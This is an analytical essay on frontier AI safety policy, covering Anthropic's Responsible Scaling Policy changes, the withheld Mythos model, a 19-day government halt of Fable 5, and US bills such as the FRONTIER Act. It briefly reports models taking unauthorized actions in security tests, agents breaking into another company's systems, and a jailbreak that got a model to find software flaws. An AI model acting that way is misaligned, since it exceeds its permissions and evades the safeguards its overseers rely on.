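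Anthropic described itself in 2023 as the first major AI company to publish such a policy. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. An ASL-2 model might give instructions for a biological weapon, but they would be no more useful than search engine results. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show some limited ability to act on its own. Anthropic (2023) gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe, a far higher threshold than American bills typically set.

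The promise covered training as well as release. If Anthropic's models became too capable for its safeguards, the company would stop training more powerful ones. When Anthropic announced the policy, it argued that this "directly incentivizes us to solve the necessary safety issues", because solving them would let it resume training.

By late 2025, 12 companies had published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted all the best practices among the 12 would have scored 54 percent.

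Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audits. The scores measure written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The vague wording still weakens the incentive to do safety work, because a developer that only "may consider" a pause can miss its own threshold and keep its revenue.

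### Safety work under the original policy

Anthropic's policy affected at least one launch in early 2025. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) reports, citing Bloomberg, that safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then almost ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were preparing their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He ordered further tests, which took almost a week. The team concluded that the model was less dangerous than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

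Anthropic made a larger effort for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025 as its first model under ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes classifiers that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block a narrow range of help with weapons. The company also offered rewards to outsiders who found ways around the classifiers. It used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. One limits how fast data can leave its secure systems, so copying a file as large as the weights would take a thief a long time and might trigger an alarm.

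Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need these safeguards, but its policy required them unless the company could show that a model was well below the threshold. This put the burden of proof on the developer. As Opus 4 approached the threshold, uncertainty about its abilities became a reason to do more safety work.

In 2026 Anthropic judged that the policy had worked in this respect. It said the ASL-3 requirements had pushed it to build more accurate classifiers, and noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. Anthropic was assessing itself, but outsiders can check that the classifiers exist, so its assessment is better evidence than Joseph's remark that staff felt the pressure of a deadline.

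The company could also change its requirements as it came close to having to meet them. Anthropic narrowed the policy's security standard on May 14, 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, and called the change a minor revision, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). The standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee set on stealing a model. Previously, the policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

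An earlier entry, from October 2024, lists ways the company had not fully met the policy's requirements. One set of evaluations finished three days late, and some evaluations left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged the risk minimal. It began tracking the gaps in technique and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed testing. Both responses may have been sensible, but Anthropic itself decided to extend the deadline it had missed.

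### The end of the promise to pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer commits it to pause on its own whenever its safeguards fall short. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons.

Anthropic often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

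Another reason was that one company might not be able to achieve the safeguards for later levels on its own. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which concluded that security able to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in before its models reached that point, but federal policy had moved toward competitiveness and growth.

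Anthropic could have kept the promise and defined the later safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the policy's intent. In 2023 it had committed to write the ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3. By February 2026, nine months after it activated ASL-3, the higher levels were still largely undefined, although it had revised the policy several times in between.

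Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors separately from what it thinks every frontier developer should have to show. The table summarizes both lists.

| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | What every frontier developer should show |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 safeguards or better ones | Individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
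| Helping expert teams make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Extend ASL-3 safeguards to more uses and advise governments on detection and response | The same for well-funded attackers, including any who steal the model |
| Having enough access and independence to sabotage critical work, such as a developer's safety research | Describe the models' abilities, its monitoring and the risk in public reports | The models will not carry out such sabotage |
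| Speeding up AI research so that two years of progress takes one | Research stronger security, log all critical development work and submit its risk report to outside review | Neither state-backed users, nor company insiders, nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic says it cannot promise to meet the last column if it acts alone. For models at the level of the final row, it still commits to delaying development and release in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead and no competitor will soon catch up. The other is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, in which case Anthropic will match them or wait. Neither situation covers a close race against a careless rival, when a developer is under the most pressure to skip safety work.

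The company now publishes risk reports every three to six months and a list of safety goals that it calls nonbinding. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on competitors posing similar risks, the board and a trust that helps oversee the company must also approve it. Outside reviewers may publish criticism but cannot stop a release.

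Anthropic argues that a careful developer that paused alone would let the least careful ones set the pace, and would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." Fudenberg and Koh's example, in which a firm with a small lead loses by slowing down alone, supports part of this argument.

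Critics saw the change as proof that such promises do not hold. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described it as the end of an experiment in voluntary self-government. He accepted that Anthropic could still plan well and act safely, but said outsiders would now have to trust its choices.

The record fits both readings. The promise led Anthropic to do safety work when it could meet the bar at a reasonable cost, as it did at ASL-3. When the next levels looked unattainable, the company changed the policy before it had to choose between stopping and breaking its promise. The economic models predict the same response to a legal bar set too high, except that a company would have to persuade a legislature to lower it.

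### Mythos and the gap over internal use

On the day the new policy took effect, Anthropic made an early version of a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, available internally. Before that, it spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's systems, a kind of review it had never done before. Staff then used the model heavily for coding and generating data, according to a later Anthropic risk assessment.

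The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In April, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. It gave access to a limited number of partner organizations through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require Anthropic to hold back the finished model. In the system card, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic stated that the decision "does not stem from" the policy's requirements, and that catastrophic risks as the policy defines them remained low. None of the policy's four thresholds covers cyberattacks, the danger that led Anthropic to hold the model back, much as China's question tests leave out jailbreaks.

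The policy also sets few requirements for models in use before general release. Anthropic must publish a discussion of an internal model's risks within 30 days of determining that the model poses significant risks beyond those of its public models. It published its assessment of Mythos Preview on April 7, six weeks after internal use began. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, points out that the policy sets no deadline for making the determination, so the company controls when the 30 days start.

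The post also argues that Anthropic probably broke a separate rule in the policy, which requires the company to discuss risks when it "publicly deploys" a significantly more capable model, because some partners had access to Mythos weeks before April 7. A commenter replied that the phrase naturally means making the model available to ordinary people. The policy does not define "publicly deploys". A law would have to define the term, because otherwise a developer could give a dangerous model to a few dozen large companies and claim not to have released it.

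Withholding the model led to safety work. In an April statement that the programmer Willison quotes, Anthropic said it wanted to offer models of this class to everyone eventually, but needed better safeguards first and would try them on a less dangerous model. Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with strong safeguards, on June 9. In the month before, it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its protections against cyberattacks.

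This is close to what supporters of deployment thresholds expect, but no rule required it, and Anthropic alone judged when the safeguards were good enough. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later wrote that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." Anthropic could still use the model internally during those months, so it gave up less by waiting than it would have under a rule that covered internal use.

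### The November delay

Anthropic also stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks after its models took unauthorized actions during security tests over the summer, and it used the time to install real-time monitoring, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and their teams had to meet set security criteria before returning to their previous work. OpenAI, whose agents had broken into another company's systems, committed to pausing one type of training for two weeks.

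In November, without a new incident, Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from that month to January. Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developer intends, and would extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

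Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic also put new frontier releases on hold until it became better at detecting misuse. The company introduced a 14-day wait before using any newly trained frontier model for research that would make later models more capable, but exempted safety research. Unlike a deployment threshold, the wait limits internal use.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the training delay, because outsiders never saw the original schedule and won't see when training begins. It still believes that Anthropic postponed something, since the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic had released its latest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9, before it announced the hold, so the products that would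 bring in revenue that quarter were already on sale.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents such steps as part of a "race to the top," in which a company's good practices attract staff and customers, and competitors then copy them. He writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but that a complete pause would be "infeasible and undesirable". He wants Congress to set limits for all frontier developers.

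Other evidence suggests that six weeks may not help much. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, cites an estimate by the evaluation organization METR that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Unless AI also speeds up their work, safety teams can therefore do only about half as much to prepare for a given gain in ability. Google, meanwhile, had released four frontier models since mid-October.

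In 2026, Anthropic held back a model that its policy allowed it to release and delayed one that it had not yet trained. This is evidence that a company will sometimes give up revenue for safety without a law. But Anthropic chose when to delay, for how long, and on what conditions each delay would end, so a competitor could not rely on it to do the same next time. Judging by the race models, developers need to be able to rely on each other in this way before they will slow down.

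### Nineteen days offline

The government's approach changed quickly in the weeks before Fable 5's release. In May, Hassett had talked about requiring proof of safety, but the executive order that President Trump signed on June 2 set up only a voluntary process for evaluating frontier models. According to Londoño, the order states that it should not be read as a system of licensing or approval before release. The order also created a clearinghouse for agencies to share information about software vulnerabilities.

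Anthropic had taken part in voluntary testing. It says the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organizations spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. On June 9, the company released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners.

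Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a government order under export controls, the rules that keep sensitive technology from foreigners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, which gave the order the effect of a recall.

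The government gave no details of its concern in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials were reacting to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had gotten past Fable 5's safeguards by having the model identify flaws in software. In one case, it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

Anthropic disputed that this was dangerous. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, removing Fable 5 did almost nothing to hinder attackers. But Anthropic made this comparison while its own product was offline, and the government did not publish its own analysis.

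Anthropic negotiated with the government for more than two weeks. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed it to restore Mythos 5 to selected American organizations. In a letter quoted in *Fable's return and fallout*, Lutnick cited "significant progress" and the company's commitment to work on standards for security assessments. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after going offline.

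Anthropic made one technical change, training a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Suppose, with invented figures, that users send a million coding requests a day and 100 of them are harmful. A classifier that stops 99 of the 100 and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest will turn away about 10,000 legitimate requests. Unlike Chinese regulators, the American government announced no limit on such mistakes, so a developer eager to get a product back on sale had good reason to block too much.

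The company also promised to give officials earlier access to any later model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, and to let them test its safeguards. It also agreed to report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide computing power for government research, and help write a voluntary standard for the industry.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others immediately began drafting one part of such a standard, a scale for the severity of a jailbreak. The draft rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two. A shared scale would have given Anthropic and the government definite criteria to argue about in June. Regulators would still have reason to check the scale,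 because developers are writing it to judge their own failures.

OpenAI soon faced similar pressure and delayed the rollout of GPT-5.6, reportedly because the White House asked it to. Officials did not need to issue a formal order, and OpenAI had just seen how one affected a competitor.

### Speed without a published standard

Londoño objects that nobody knows what made these models too dangerous to release, or what would have made them safe enough. The industry had no reason to expect export controls as a penalty, and Anthropic got them lifted through private talks. He concludes that a supposedly voluntary system had become licensing in practice, and that companies that refuse the tests can expect retaliation.

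Anthropic's experience was arguably worse than that, because the government halted its model even though the company had cooperated with the tests. A developer in this position cannot estimate how much particular safety work would improve its chance of staying on the market, which is the Δp in the simple economic model. It can be more confident that good relations with officials will help. Some of the effort put into those relations may improve safety, as early government testing could, but some will not. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. Such checks would let a company comply with the next order without making its model any safer.

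Defenders of the halt can reply that the government acted quickly, three days after release, and ended the restriction less than three weeks later. The FAA, by comparison, left the 737 MAX in service for months after its first crash. If the jailbreak had exposed Mythos-level abilities to the public, a regulator that first had to publish a standard and hold hearings might have acted too late. The halt also led to the repair of a specific weakness within days. And it showed that a government will interrupt a leading company's revenue, which carmakers in the 1970s had good reason to doubt.

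A law could let officials suspend a model immediately but require them to publish their reasons soon afterward, with a right of appeal. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." It also warned that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new frontier releases if officials applied that standard to every developer, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak.

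### The White House Accord

The administration next relied on companies' internal controls. On September 29, 2026, developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), describes the Accord as a set of voluntary commitments and explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. According to Amodei, the Accord encourages developers to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic had already promised to admit them.

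Embedded evaluators could resolve some of the doubts about Anthropic's unverifiable delays, because they might see training schedules and internal use as well as finished models. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi welcomes the idea but reports that developers have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that audits and risk reports can restrain a company that wants to evade them, unless someone can act on the findings.

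On December 3 the White House set dates for the Accord. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The auditors will therefore start before the standards exist, and the commitments they will check remain voluntary.

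## American bills that would forbid or halt the release of a model

A company that signed the White House Accord can still release a model that its auditors consider unsafe. Some American bills would instead forbid a developer to release a model that poses too much risk. Others would let the developer decide whether to release a model but allow officials or a judge to halt it. As of early December 2026, California, New York and Congress had not enacted any such ban or power.

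### "Unreasonable risk" in California and New York

California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The bill forbade a developer to release such a model, or to use it internally for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from biological or chemical weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage.

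New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar ban. A large developer could not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm." The threshold for critical harm was 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

Neither bill gave a figure for unreasonable risk. The standard resembles the one in negligence law, where courts often ask whether a precaution was worth its cost. Suppose a release carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $50 billion in harm, and a $10 million safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent $25 million of expected harm, so a court would probably find it unreasonable to release the model without it. If the safeguard cost $100 million, the developer could argue that leaving it out was reasonable.

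The developer would have made this judgment itself, since neither state's bill required an official to approve the release. A court would have reviewed the decision only if the attorney general sued. SB 1047 also reserved its largest fines for violations that had already done harm or that posed an imminent threat to public safety.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting mainly to its coverage threshold. He said that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the controversy led legislators to focus on transparency the following year, although RAISE as first passed would still have barred some releases.

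California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 without a ban on release. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they decide whether to release a model. They must also follow the framework or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill and praised its reliance on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

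SB 53 therefore makes a company's own safety threshold legally binding, but the company chooses the threshold and can lower it if it publishes a justification. Anthropic could drop its promise to pause even though the law was in force. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. This means a company can make stricter promises in its own policy than in the document the state enforces.

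New York's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk also failed to become law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to replace most of its text with provisions modeled on California's SB 53. The final law takes effect in January 2027 and requires faster incident reports than SB 53 does.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same pattern more widely among state proposals. The strictest failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. These laws probably create little new safety work at companies that already meet their requirements. But they can make other developers adopt the same practices, and they make it harder for any developer to quietly abandon one.

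### A federal test without a pass mark

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have the Department of Energy test models trained with more than 10^26 operations for dangers such as loss of control and use in weapons. Developers could not deploy a model unless they took part in the testing and gave the department the information it asked for, which could include the model's weights. Developers that deployed a model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

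Under the bill, a developer that cooperated fully could release a model even if it did badly in every test. Safety work would therefore not change its chance of being allowed to release a model, although bad results in the federal tests might frighten customers or help someone suing the company. The department would use the results to propose permanent oversight, possibly including licenses, and Congress would have to decide whether to adopt it.

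OpenAI proposed something similar in June 2026. Its blueprint includes a mandatory pre-release evaluation by CAISI, the government body that tested the Chinese models. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) notes that CAISI could not block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without an evaluation result.

### The FRONTIER Act's benefit test

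The most detailed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes it as part of a broader package, the Great American AI Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations into three tiers.

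| Tier | Size over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any size | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Also follow a published safety framework, hire a yearly compliance auditor and normally report on the risks of internal use every three months |
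| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Also hire a licensed independent evaluator, which reports at least every six months |

Because the upper tiers require both revenue and spending, a start-up that had spent $12 billion but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. It could use a powerful model internally for years without a safety framework or an outside evaluator. The Commerce Department could raise the coverage thresholds but not lower them, even if better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing power.

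For the very large developers, the evaluator judges whether safeguards reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." The bill defines this as enough protection to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk," given the size and probability of both. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, which is the usual threshold in American bills. It must also have a listed cause, such as help with a weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

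Suppose a very large developer builds a model called Heron. The evaluator expects it to bring $40 billion of benefits a year and fears a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. If p is the yearly probability of that catastrophe, Heron meets the standard when

p × $1 trillion < $40 billion,

or when p is below 4 percent. That is 4,000 times the level of 1 in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues suggested for the worst risks. The permitted risk also rises with the benefits, so a model twice as useful could be twice as likely to cause the same disaster.

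The result depends heavily on p, which nobody can estimate well. If the evaluator thinks p is between 0.1 and 10 percent, the expected harm is between $1 billion and $100 billion, and Heron could pass or fail. The Commerce Department would license only evaluators whose methods it considered adequate, and could set minimum requirements for their assessments. These rules could make the estimates more consistent, but the department would need good methods to choose from.

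Suppose the evaluator settles on 6 percent and recommends stronger safeguards against biological weapons. The developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the evaluator then has seven days to say whether the response is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer must send the findings to the Commerce Department and publish a summary. None of these steps stops the developer from releasing Heron in the meantime.

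The bill lets the developer decide whether to release a model or use it internally, but the developer's framework must explain how it makes that decision. The developer can be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing to hire an evaluator, denying access or misrepresenting the facts to the department, but the bill lists no fine for failing the benefit test. The department would write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which could give the evaluator's recommendations more force. Without such rules, the test would put pressure on developers through publicity and the fear of lawsuits, but it would not block a release.

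### Forty-five days and then ninety

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk," whichever tier its developer was in. An evaluator that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too urgent. If the Secretary skipped it for Heron, the case could proceed as follows.

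| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, and Heron goes offline |
| 10 | The developer requests a hearing on the last day allowed |
| 40 | The Secretary's deadline for deciding the developer's challenge |
| 42 | The Secretary issues a final order |
| 45 | The provisional order would have lapsed without a final one |
| 132 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary makes a new finding and renews it for up to 90 days |

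At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. Courts could not review the provisional order at this stage, except on constitutional grounds. A final order would need published reasons, and the developer could challenge it in the federal district court in Washington. The court could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

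An order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. The developer can apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. Suppose Heron earns $30 million a day, and spending $60 million on a better classifier would get it back on sale 30 days sooner. The developer would recover $900 million of revenue, so it would have a strong reason to do the work, and it would know from the order what the work has to achieve. Anthropic had no such list of conditions when the government halted its models in June.

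Violating an order could cost the developer up to $10 million a day, which is less than Heron earns. Prison is the stronger deterrent, since anyone who willfully violated an order could be sentenced to up to ten years. An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so the developer could not evade the order by slightly retraining Heron and renaming it.

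Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to halt a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would make it harder to repeat the June halt without reasons or a hearing, though a government could still try to justify an order on other grounds.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside evaluation or report incidents. The ban on state rules about outside evaluation covers any requirement to obtain certification or "other approval" before release, so states could not require such approval for catastrophic risks, and the bill would not require it nationally. It is less clear whether a state could still pass a ban like SB 1047's, which needed no outside approval. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework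 for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful overall because it would override so many state laws.

### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's essay

On June 10, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block or deter dangerous releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic called for mandatory independent testing in an accompanying framework, which listed four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development.

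In October, Politico published the draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, only a federal judge could halt a model, and only for a foreseeable and imminent risk. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the harm had to be as large as in the FRONTIER Act and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. AI that speeds up AI development was not grounds for a halt. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that the draft barred all other federal agencies and officials from suspending a model.

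Amodei published five principles for legislation in November. Developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, submit it to outside tests, and host embedded evaluators. They would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion column, the last principle would have an agency such as CAISI set safety and security requirements for each level of capability and block the training or release of models that did not meet them.

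That principle is a full deployment threshold, and it also covers training. If the agency required strong protection against theft for any model as capable as Heron, the developer could not release Heron until that protection was in place, even if nobody could show that a disaster was near.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft | Amodei's November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can halt a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | A government agency, following a defined procedure |
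| Grounds | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk | A foreseeable and imminent catastrophe from one of three causes | Unacceptable risk, including too few safeguards for a model's capabilities |
| Private evaluators | Licensed | Registered but not licensed | Licensed |
| State laws | Overrides them in three areas | Overrides them in the same three areas | Leaves states largely free to go further |

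Charlie Bullock, the policy director of the research organization LawAI, thinks Anthropic's lobbying contradicts Amodei's essay. He called the essay very good, but noted that the company had supported exactly one federal bill, which contained none of what the essay describes. "Anthropic has to be judged on the basis of its actions," Bullock said, in comments that Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026) reproduces. He predicts that the company will keep opposing strong laws, and suggests that someone test this by writing the bill Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

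Bullock's first reaction to the draft had been milder. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects posts in which Bullock called it "pretty reasonable" and said it gave evaluators better access than the FRONTIER Act. He also accepted that someone who took safety seriously might limit the power to halt models if they didn't trust the executive branch to use it responsibly. Anthropic had reason for such distrust after June.

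Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, gave the company's account in a statement that appears in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said the draft put the June framework into legal language for a few congressional offices that had asked to see it. He said it did not include everything the company wanted, and that some of Amodei's later ideas were too new to put into a bill. He also said that the draft took its definition of catastrophe from California law, that it was probably time to reconsider that definition, and that Anthropic would revise the section on state laws.

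This explains why the October draft lacked a waiting period for self-improvement, which Amodei had only recently begun to develop. But the June framework had already called for a power to block dangerous releases, so this does not explain why the draft allowed a halt only for an imminent risk. Cimino said the power should not be so hard to use that nobody uses it when needed. He also said the draft would leave export controls in place, which seems to conflict with the reported ban on any other agency suspending a model. Amodei has since promised to make passing his principles a top priority, so Bullock's test is still fair.

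### Evaluators who need the developer's money

Under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, developers choose and pay their evaluators. Bullock fears that without licenses, evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Anthropic's draft forbids payments that depend on the result, but a developer can reward a lenient evaluator by hiring it again.

The FRONTIER Act would go further, letting the Commerce Department refuse or revoke a license, set rules on conflicts of interest, and order an extra assessment at any time. An evaluator would lose its license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether evaluators remained independent of the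 industry.

Whether licensing works depends on how often the department catches lenient evaluators. Suppose an evaluator that writes a strict report has a 50 percent chance of losing a $30 million contract, an expected loss of $15 million. A lenient report avoids that loss, but if the department discovers the leniency, the evaluator loses its license and $150 million in future income. The evaluator has a financial reason to be strict only if the chance of discovery is above 10 percent.

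The bill also removes the pressure of lawsuits by protecting licensed evaluators from being sued over catastrophes, except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Without this protection, few firms might take the work, because none could pay for a catastrophe. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government staff might do the assessments faster and more independently, since there are only about five leading developers. That would avoid the problem of payment, but the government would have to hire enough experts.

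An independent evaluator also needs reliable methods. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, quoted by Common Dreams, argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become. They expect developers to get "a stamp of approval" from judgments about individual models and continue as before. In the Heron example, an honest evaluator could have reported any figure from 0.1 to 10 percent. Evaluators could more easily check narrower requirements, such as whether thieves could copy the weights or whether known jailbreaks still work.

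### Waiting until the danger is imminent

A government that can halt a model only when catastrophe is imminent may act too late. Someone using Heron to develop a pathogen might need six months, and the government would have to notice and act within that time. Imminent danger would be even harder to prove if the model were hiding its intentions.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, argues that Anthropic's draft would make matters worse. The Commerce Department would have to show in detail why nothing short of a halt would prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. Calvin also thinks the draft would take away powers that state courts have now. Hashim (2026) likewise concludes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it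 is today.

The word "imminent" is less restrictive in the FRONTIER Act. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of serious harm. On a literal reading, this covers a present risk even if the disaster itself is not near. Heron would pose an imminent catastrophic risk once it gave material help to people trying to make pathogens, even if none of them could finish for months. A court might read the definition more narrowly, because otherwise "imminent" would add almost nothing.

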